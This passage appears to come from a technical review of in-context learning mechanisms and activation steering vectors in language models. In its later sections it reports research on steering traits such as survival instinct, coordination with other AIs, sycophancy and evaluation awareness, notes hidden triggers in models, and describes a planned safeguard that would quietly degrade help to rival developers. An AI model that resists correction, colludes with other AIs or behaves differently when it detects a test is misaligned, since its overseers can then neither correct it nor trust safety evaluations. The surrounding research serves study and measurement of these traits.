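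Theoretical models of in-context learning often assume that a transformer attends most to the demonstrations whose inputs resemble the new input. Results on the ambiguous prompts mostly contradict this. On one task in the slides, the function vector's accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.39 when the researchers computed the last token's query vector from a prompt with a different final input, and to 0.19 when they computed it from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations. Which examples the heads attended to therefore depended more on the demonstrations than on the new input, though capitalization was an exception.

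All ten tasks map a short input to a short output, as in the original work on function vectors. The sum describes only how the vector forms, and later layers may still combine it nonlinearly with the query.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before anyone had described function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" and makes it more likely as the next word. A function-vector head is an attention head with a large indirect effect in the test by Todd and colleagues.

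Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score heads for induction, they gave the models a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. During the repetition, they measured the share of each head's attention that went to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

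In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector and induction scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads were at around the same percentiles for function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors, which makes it hard to tell which mechanism matters.

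Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads in two ways, each time replacing a head's output with its average over many tasks. First, they removed the top heads on each score. Few-shot accuracy fell more without the function-vector heads, but removing induction heads also lowered it somewhat. Second, they removed the top heads on each score except any that were also in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly.

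The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because researchers identify them by their effect on correct answers in prompts with demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on one set of tasks and tested the models without them on another. This rules out heads that matter only for the tasks used to find them, but it doesn't make the two selection rules equivalent. The near-zero effect of the remaining induction heads is more informative.

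The finding that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy also seems to contradict earlier studies that credited induction heads with in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to how the studies measured in-context learning. The earlier ones tested how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affects this measure more than removing function-vector heads does, but removing function-vector heads has the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. Model size also matters, because in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

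Yin and Steinhardt tracked how the heads develop using saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

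Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may help a head learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This doesn't explain how function-vector heads that never had high induction scores form. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism. If so, removing the heads with little induction should do less damage, but it did a lot. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

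The boundary may also depend on what counts as a match. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the heads that retrieve information from the demonstrations are induction heads, but they match on a feature that marks a token's class. The standard score, which uses repeated random tokens, could miss such heads.

### Recognizing a task and learning it

A model needs at least two abilities to answer from demonstrations, which researchers call task recognition and task learning. In a prompt with labeled film reviews, task recognition means identifying that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and task learning means inferring which reviews get which label.

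Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads behind the two abilities. The unembedding matrix contains a vector $u_y$ for each possible label $y$, and together these vectors span a small subspace. For a head with output $a$ at the last token, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

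where $P$ projects onto the subspace of the labels and $y^*$ is the correct label. A head with a high TR score writes strongly into the subspace, whichever label it favors. A high TL score means that the part of the output inside the subspace points toward the correct label and away from the others.

The main tests used Llama3-8B, seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still mostly answered with a valid label but often chose the wrong one.

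In a second test, the researchers changed the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, removing the learning heads made almost no further difference, because there was no rule left to learn. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had far less effect, because those heads had been selected for the original labels.

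Induction heads overlapped mostly with recognition heads, and removing them greatly reduced accuracy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads had little effect only when they kept the heads that scored high on both mechanisms. In classification, moreover, the possible answers appear in the prompt, so a head that copies earlier labels is useful even if it can't identify the correct one.

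Yang, Cho and Inoue also built vectors from the two sets of heads and added them to zero-shot prompts. On classification tasks, the recognition vectors restored accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while the learning vectors helped much less. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, a language model acting as judge gave the best ratings to reviews written with the learning vectors. The high accuracy of an added vector in classification may therefore come largely from the vector limiting the answers to the right set. Open-ended text has no such set, so a vector can't help in that way.

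### When in the prompt the representation is present

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, examines at which tokens the model represents the task. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models. Every demonstration had the form "Q: hot A: cold", so the same formatting tokens recurred throughout the prompt.

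The researchers extracted task vectors as Hendel and colleagues had done, from the colon just before the answer, and inserted them in zero-shot prompts. They then did the same with the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A", each time searching for the best layer. In most tasks, only the vectors from the colon before the answer worked, and those from the other tokens gave an accuracy close to zero.

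Yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated from almost any of the other tokens. Accuracy stayed high for nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, which suggests the classifier did not rely only on differences in wording between tasks. The model seems to encode the task throughout the prompt, but only the tokens where an answer is due seem to encode it in a form that can drive the answer.

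The two kinds of information partly overlap. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the researchers trained classifiers on the other formatting tokens and applied them to the colon before the answer. The classifiers identified every simple task correctly and were 75 to 80% accurate on the harder list tasks. Part of the representation thus stays the same across tokens, and the colon adds something that makes it effective.

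More demonstrations produced better task vectors in 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions were counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The Gemma 3 models were much better at counting with 32 demonstrations, but the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting requires the model to keep a running total, and the researchers suggest that one vector at one token may not capture this.

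Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* reports a related build-up in three other model families. The heads that apply an abstract rule already worked before the models became accurate, and each head's causal contribution grew up to eightfold between one and ten demonstrations.

The representation can be short-lived when a task requires several answers. In one mixed task, "upper, Greece, artists" should become "lower, Athens, artistes", which requires an antonym, a capital and a French translation. A task vector from the colon produced only the first answer. The vectors for the later answers formed at the commas before them. When researchers transferred these vectors to the matching commas in a zero-shot prompt, the next answer was right in 20 to 46% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% when they used the colon's vector there. Each comma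 vector helped with only one answer, and the answers after that were almost always wrong.

The researchers suspect that scale explains why function vectors failed in Gemma 3, where task vectors worked. The residual stream in Gemma 3 grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and the model's normalization may make an added vector too weak to matter. This is plausible because the Gemma 2 experiments in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* succeeded with a search over scaling factors of up to 30. Until someone runs a similar search on Gemma 3, the failure is weak evidence about whether its heads carry function vectors.

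### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

Commercial language models learn from so much text that it's hard to say why they develop task vectors. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial tasks. In the main type of task, each prompt showed inputs $x$ with outputs $w \cdot x$, where $w$ was a hidden list of six weights. These weights defined the task, and the model had to infer them from the examples.

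A three-layer model did develop task vectors. When given a task vector instead of examples, it predicted outputs with a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. It did better with the examples themselves, so the vector held only part of what the model had inferred from them.

The vectors appeared when each output directly followed its input, but not when a separator came between them, as it does in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues. In deeper models, information about the task was spread over several layers, and inserting a vector from any single layer worked less well. With eight layers and normal training, the vectors did barely better than random guessing. A model can therefore be good at in-context learning without storing the task in one place.

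Yang, Lin and colleagues trained models to form task vectors by adding a second objective, which rewarded the models for answering zero-shot prompts correctly after their own task vectors were inserted. When they chose a middle or late layer, inserting the vector worked almost as well as giving examples in the prompt. The models also did as well as before, or better, on prompts unlike those in training, such as ones where the rule changed partway through.

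Extraction methods designed for text may fail to capture numerical tasks. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and in-context vectors on small GPT-2 models trained on numerical functions. On prompts longer than any in training, the models lost their ability to learn from the examples, and neither kind of vector restored it. Their own method, which takes a weighted sum of all the heads in each layer and learns the weights by gradient descent, worked better on both numbers and text.

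*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives a more precise idea of what such a vector can contain. Its models learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain counted as a task. As training went on, vectors from different chains became easier to tell apart, and they encoded the probability that each chain had produced the sequence so far.

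### The limits of a single vector

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes the Linear Combination Conjecture, which holds that a task vector is a weighted sum of the original demonstrations and that, after insertion, it works as a single demonstration. The decomposition into sub-vectors fits the first claim well but doesn't bear on the second, because a sum of ten contributions could still do things that no single demonstration can.

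The argument for a limit starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention, which gets pairs of vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$ related by an unknown matrix, $y_i = W x_i$. The best that one layer can do is to estimate the matrix from the $n$ demonstrations as

$$\hat{W} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

and apply the estimate to the query. If a task vector is one combined demonstration, with input $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and output $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, the estimate becomes

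$$\hat{W}_{\mathrm{tv}} \propto \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector, $\bar{y}$. The query can change only the size and sign of the prediction.

Switching the case of a letter, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", shows what goes wrong. As a toy version, represent "a" by $e_a = (1,0)$ and "A" by $e_A = (0,1)$, and take the two demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a". Keeping them separate gives the first matrix below, and combining them with equal weights gives the second:

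$$e_A e_a^\top + e_a e_A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (e_A + e_a)(e_a + e_A)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix correctly swaps the two letters. The second sends both to $(1,1)$, halfway between "a" and "A", so the output identifies the letter but not its case. Giving one demonstration more weight makes the mapping work in that demonstration's direction but fail in the other.

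The problem doesn't depend on the choice of vectors. Suppose a rank-one matrix turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. All its outputs lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$. Then $y$ is either $x$, as in copying, or $-x$, which the researchers liken to antonyms.

They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. For each pair of sets, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, they measured the accuracy of the mapping in one direction, in the reverse direction, and in both directions mixed together:

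| Task (Llama-7B) | One way: demonstrations / vector | Reverse: demonstrations / vector | Mixed: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
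| Present and past tense | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |

The first row is the clearest evidence. The model switches case perfectly with demonstrations, but only 55% of the time with the task vector. As in the toy example, it tends to produce the correct letter in an arbitrary case. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the model also does poorly on these mixed tasks with demonstrations. The two exceptions matched the prediction, with the vector scoring 0.98 on copying and 0.73 on antonyms, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 for demonstrations.

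Taken literally, however, the argument rules out a task that models can do. A rank-one matrix maps every input onto a single line, so it couldn't turn "a" into "A" and also "b" into "B" unless "A" and "B" lay on the same line. With a task vector, Llama-7B capitalizes letters across the whole alphabet with an accuracy of 0.91, so the later layers of a real model must do more than the linear theory allows. The conjecture may still hold in a looser sense, because a single example such as "a → A" doesn't show whether the rule is to capitalize or to switch case, and a blend of examples in both directions may be just as uninformative.

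The theory also predicts that task vectors form at the arrows between inputs and outputs, where Yang, Lin and colleagues found none in their small models. In the theory's simplified transformer, the sums at the arrows don't make predictions more accurate. They become useful only if training randomly deletes tokens, because they then act as backup copies of the demonstrations. Without these deletions, training may not lead a small model to form them.

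If one vector amounts to one demonstration, several vectors should carry more. In Llama-13B, the researchers replaced the state at every arrow in a prompt with a separate task vector, instead of replacing only the state at the last arrow. On the mixed tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without any vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. As predicted, the additional vectors improved accuracy, but only slightly, and many of the mixed tasks remained unsolved.

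*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) uses a different intervention, a task operator, which rescales the output of each attention head and also adds a vector to it. The rescaling makes the effect depend on what the head has computed for the current query, which adding a fixed vector at the same point can't do.

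## How behavioral steering vectors are built from contrasting prompts

To build a steering vector, researchers usually start with a trait they want to strengthen or weaken, such as cheerfulness, honesty or readiness to refuse. They use pairs of prompts rather than demonstrations of a task, and the two prompts in a pair differ, as far as possible, only in that trait. They run the model on both prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. This should cancel out whatever the prompts have in common and leave a vector for the trait. In-context vectors also come from paired texts.

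### "Love" minus "Hate"

In August 2023, Turner and colleagues presented one of the simplest versions, Activation Addition. It needs a single pair of prompts and no training. To make GPT-2-XL write more affectionately, the method works like this:

1. Take the prompts "Love" and "Hate". If one has fewer tokens, pad it with spaces until they match.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual stream just before a chosen layer, at every token.
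3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, token by token.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the first tokens at the same layer, and let the run continue.

With $p_+$ for "Love" and $p_-$ for "Hate", the vector for each of the altered positions is

$$v = \mathbf{h}_\ell(p_+) - \mathbf{h}_\ell(p_-)$$

Todd and colleagues add a function vector at the last token, where the model is about to answer. Activation Addition adds its vector at the start of the prompt, so in a longer prompt the vector can affect the next word only through attention heads in later layers that read the altered positions.

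GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the vector, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it. Turner and colleagues picked the most compelling of three samples for such examples, so they show what the method can do but not how often it works. In a more informative test, which counted wedding-related words, a "weddings" vector applied at the best layer got the model to mention weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without the vector.

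The wedding vector used a blank negative prompt, but this didn't work for "Love". When the researchers subtracted a blank prompt instead of "Hate" and added the result at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk" and more insults. This is probably because the activations for "Love" also encode many properties unrelated to affection, such as being a single word for a strong feeling. "Hate" shares these properties, so subtracting it removes them, while subtracting a blank prompt leaves them in. This is one example at one setting, though, and a larger coefficient might have helped.

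### Whether the vector is a prompt in disguise

Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a "weddings" vector at the start of the residual stream does more than typing "weddings" at the start of the prompt. They compared the effects on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences from wedding-related documents by 12.5%, and typing the word lowered it by 11%. On unrelated sentences, typing the word raised perplexity by 13.2%, while the vector left it almost unchanged.

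They also built a vector from "Anger" and "Calm" using only the word embeddings, which the model has before its first layer. Adding this vector at layer 20 had little or no effect on the tone of the text. The usual vector, taken from the activations at layer 20, made the text abusive. The earlier layers must therefore turn the embeddings into something more useful for steering.

The method failed on an arbitrary rule. The positive prompt was an instruction to follow the word "goose" with a scream, and the negative prompt was "I can say goose". Given a text about geese in New York, the steered model produced near-gibberish. Function vectors do encode rules, such as giving a word's antonym, but the model has already learned those. Turner and colleagues doubt that adding to activations can teach a model a new skill.

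### What steering costs in fluency

A 2024 revision of the paper added tests on larger models. For toxicity, Turner and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to draw offensive continuations, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. With the love-minus-hate vector, the toxicity of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, fell 16%, from 0.134 to 0.112. But its disfluency, measured as the text's perplexity under a GPT-3 model, rose 55%, from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were smaller in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

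Prompting OPT to be less toxic gave much worse scores, 0.200 for toxicity and 54.3 for disfluency. This doesn't show that vectors work better than prompts in general, because Turner and colleagues took the prompting result from earlier work that sampled text with different settings. The prompt was also a weak baseline, since it made the model more toxic than no prompt at all.

A coefficient that is too large can make the text incoherent. With a coefficient of 100, a wedding vector made GPT-2-XL write broken sentences about weddings. Even within a workable range, a vector's effect at one coefficient does not guarantee its effect at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on which of four coefficients multiplies it. He optimized the vector for this purpose, so a simple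 difference between two prompts may not behave the same way. His result is a counterexample to the view that a vector's direction represents a concept and its length represents the strength of that concept. Turner and colleagues hold a version of this view, the linear representation hypothesis, and regard the success of steering as evidence for it.

### Reading a concept before changing it

Two prompts can differ in ways the researcher didn't intend, so Zou, Phan and colleagues used many pairs in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), typically built from 5 to 128 texts. The paper covers representation reading, which finds a direction in the model's activations that tracks a property, and representation control, which changes the activations to alter the model's behavior.

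To find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, they put each text into a template that asks the model how much of the concept the text contains. They save the activation at the last token, then pair up the texts and subtract one activation from the other in each pair. Finally, they compute the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary the most:

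$$v = \mathrm{PC}_1\big\{\mathbf{h}(s_i) - \mathbf{h}(s_j)\big\}$$

The vector $v$ is called the reading vector. Its dot product with the activation for a new text measures how much of the concept is present.

The procedure finds the direction without labels, but a principal component has no built-in sign, so the researcher needs a few labeled examples to tell which end stands for "true" and which for "false".

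Zou and colleagues distinguish concepts from functions. Concepts, such as truthfulness, morality or happiness, are things the model can judge in a text. Functions are processes the model carries out, such as lying, seeking power or following instructions. To extract a function, they put the same instruction and response in two prompts, one that calls for the function and one that doesn't. They save activations at every token of the response, because the model has to carry out the function each time it writes a token.

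Here the differences all run the same way, for example from dishonest to honest. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average of its inputs, which would remove the direction that the differences share. The formula for functions avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference.

In work on function vectors, "function" instead means a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from countries to capitals. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the categories of concept and function and adds "task", which it ties to a particular user query. Its examples of functions include answering in Spanish, which is close to what the English-to-French function vector did when it made GPT-J continue in French.

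A reading vector can reveal information that the model's answers don't. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned the highest probability to the correct answer on 29.9% of the multiple-choice questions. When the researchers chose answers with a reading vector instead, accuracy was 66 to 70%, depending on the texts used to build the vector.

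A direction that is good for reading may still be useless for control, since it may only correlate with the property. To show that it has a causal effect, researchers have to change it. Zou and colleagues do so by adding or subtracting the vector, or by projecting it out:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

This removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest.

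"Representation Engineering" reports that contrast vectors are more effective for control than a fixed vector. A contrast vector is made by running the current input under two opposing prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other, so it fits that input. This takes extra computation for every input, which a fixed vector avoids.

### Averaging over answers to multiple-choice questions

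*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, December 2023) combined the subtraction from Activation Addition with a large set of prompt pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its makers would like. The letter for "yes" matches corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes, and the letter for "no" matches its opposite.

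The researchers save the activation at the answer letter in both versions, subtract, and average over the dataset $D$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\Big[\mathbf{h}_\ell(p,c_+) - \mathbf{h}_\ell(p,c_-)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_+$ is the letter for the behavior and $c_-$ is the other letter. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, a much tighter contrast than "Love" and "Hate". But each difference also contains the difference between the letters A and B, which cancels out only if the behavior corresponds to A about as often as to B.

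In principal component plots, the activations always separate by answer letter, and from about a third of the way through the layers they also separate by behavior. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation by behavior appears suddenly at layer 10. Steering this model worked best at layer 13. A vector from that layer also worked when applied at other layers, until its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

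Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviors on 50 new questions each. The scores below are the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gives to the answer matching the behavior. The first three columns are labeled by coefficient and use no system prompt. The last two use a system prompt that instructs the model to show the behavior.

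| Behavior | −1 | 0 | +1 | System prompt, no vector | System prompt, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
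| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering changes corrigibility as intended in both directions. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, falls from 0.63 to 0.56 when the vector is subtracted, but it also falls slightly, to 0.60, when the vector is added. The same method had a clearer effect on free text in the 7B model, where GPT-4's average rating for sycophancy rose from 0.58 to 1.26, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 10.

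For four of the seven behaviors, the vector alone raised the score more than the system prompt alone. The prompt was better for the other three. Using both gave the highest score for five behaviors, which suggests that the vector has an effect that the written instruction doesn't.

Questions about whether a model would consent to a change measure what it says about itself, which may not match how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting vectors in four open-weight models. They steered each model while it answered questionnaires about risk and while it performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed its questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed its behavior on the tasks. A vector that works on multiple-choice questions about a trait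 therefore needs a separate test on behavior.

The side effects in Llama 2 13B Chat looked small. On a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the seven vectors. But multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers, as Harabor and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt* when they tried to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models by steering.

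Steering may also get harder in larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied the method to the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models and found that the effect on refusal shrank with size. They fitted an exponential curve to the results, but a curve with three free parameters fitted to three models is weak evidence of the trend beyond them. In all three, subtracting the vector had more effect than adding it. The refusal scores in the table show the same imbalance, perhaps because safety training had already made the models refuse so often that adding the vector could not increase refusal much.

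### Few-shot prompting as a competitor

The obvious way to compare the two lines of work would be to test a vector against demonstrations of the same trait. Panickssery and colleagues left few-shot prompting out of their main tests because it steered the models less well than system prompts in initial experiments. So their results can't show how a vector built from contrasting prompts compares with demonstrations of the same behavior.

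In *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make models more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the head's output whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question was true. The best classifier reached 83.3% accuracy, while many were no better than chance. They selected the 48 heads, out of 1,024, with the most accurate classifiers.

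For each selected attention head, "Inference-Time Intervention" subtracts the head's average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. The difference gives a direction, and the method shifts the head's output in that direction at every token the model generates. The size of the shift is a coefficient times the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.

Todd and colleagues also select heads, but by their effect on the model's answers rather than by what a classifier can detect in them. Selection helped in both cases. Shifting all the heads gave LLaMA-7B a score of 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for shifting only the selected ones. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment.

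The average difference also worked better than the direction the classifiers had learned, which scored 34.8%. A random direction scored 31.2%, barely above the unmodified model's 30.5%. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li and colleagues then prompted LLaMA-7B with example questions and answers from 5% of TruthfulQA. This few-shot prompting scored 49.5% on the benchmark, compared with 43.5% for the intervention using the same amount of data. Combining the two scored 51.4%, so the vectors added little to truthfulness once the demonstrations were in the prompt.

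### Persona vectors and current uses

Most of these results come from long-superseded models, but researchers still use the basic method. Its best-known recent form is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as evil and sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one that calls for the trait and one that suppresses it. A second model grades the answers for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fail. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtract the average for one prompt from the average for the other.

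The vector therefore comes from text that the model wrote itself, whereas contrastive activation addition supplies the answer letters. The negative prompt doesn't have to ask for the opposite behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, it only asks the model to be helpful.

Researchers use persona vectors to steer models, to monitor how fine-tuning changes them, and to filter harmful training data. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors for 53 traits to audit open-weight models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found that they already worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining but could still steer the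 finished chat model, so vectors that point in quite different directions can push a model toward the same trait.

Another common target is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make safety tests misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a vector for it from 16 contrasting pairs and tests it on six open-weight models. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release using vectors that included some built from pairs describing a scenario as real or fictional, and the model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that steering Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding environments.

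Anthropic also planned to use steering vectors in a released product. The original safeguards for Fable 5 were meant to make the model less effective at helping to develop rival language models, without telling the user. In the June 10 text that Willison (2026) quotes, steering vectors are one of the possible methods. A day later, Anthropic changed the system card to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model instead.

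Contrasting pairs can also target a fault in a model's reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat itself in loops, and made it better at mathematics. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to activation steering. GPT-6 Astra had written pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to compute a direction for looping. The edit moves the small model's activations along that direction by an amount that depends on the activations.

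## In-context vectors, and how they compare with function vectors in tests

In November 2023, a month after the first papers on task vectors and function vectors, Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou proposed in-context vectors, which also replace the demonstrations in a prompt. A typical demonstration for their method is a pair of sentences, one toxic and one reworded to be polite. The model processes each sentence separately, never as a pair, and the vector comes from the difference between their activations. The method is therefore named after in-context learning but builds its vector by contrasting examples, as steering research does.

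### From demonstrations to a direction

The case for the name rests on what demonstrations do to an attention head. Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, both write out the algebra. For a token in the query, the head's output is

$$a = \mu\, a_D + (1-\mu)\, a_Q = a_Q + \mu\,(a_D - a_Q)$$

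Here $a_Q$ is the output the head would give if it attended only to the query, $a_D$ is the output if it attended only to the demonstrations, and $\mu$ is the share of its attention weight on the demonstrations. Demonstrations in the prompt shift the output by $\mu(a_D - a_Q)$, and an in-context vector should produce a similar shift without them.

The identity is exact for a single head, but it holds for any text placed before the query. Liu and colleagues apply it to the instruction "Think step by step". The identity is a reason to look for a vector, but it doesn't show how to compute one. Both $\mu$ and $a_D$ also depend on the query, so one fixed vector can only approximate the shift.

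For that, the method uses pairs of texts $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ has the desired property and $x_i$ lacks it. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), who use the method in *Safety Arithmetic*, describe it in these steps:

1. Run the model on each text separately. Save the state of the last token at every layer, and join these states into one long vector, $\mathbf{h}(x_i)$ or $\mathbf{h}(y_i)$. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, this vector has 131,072 entries.
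2. Subtract $\mathbf{h}(x_i)$ from $\mathbf{h}(y_i)$ for each pair.
3. Find the first principal direction of the differences.
4. Cut this direction into one piece per layer. During a run, multiply each piece by a coefficient and add it to the state of every token at its layer.
5. Rescale each altered state to its original length.

The third step solves

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(u\cdot\big[\mathbf{h}(y_i)-\mathbf{h}(x_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

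where $m$ is the number of pairs. As with reading vectors, the researcher has to choose the sign of $v$. The rescaling keeps the states from growing but doesn't limit how far they turn. With a large enough coefficient, every state points almost entirely along the vector.

Any demonstration can supply an input-output pair, but the differences between inputs and outputs are useful only if they point in a similar direction. In detoxification they all point from rude to polite, but in an antonym task they have no common direction, for the same reason that no fixed offset can turn every word into its opposite.

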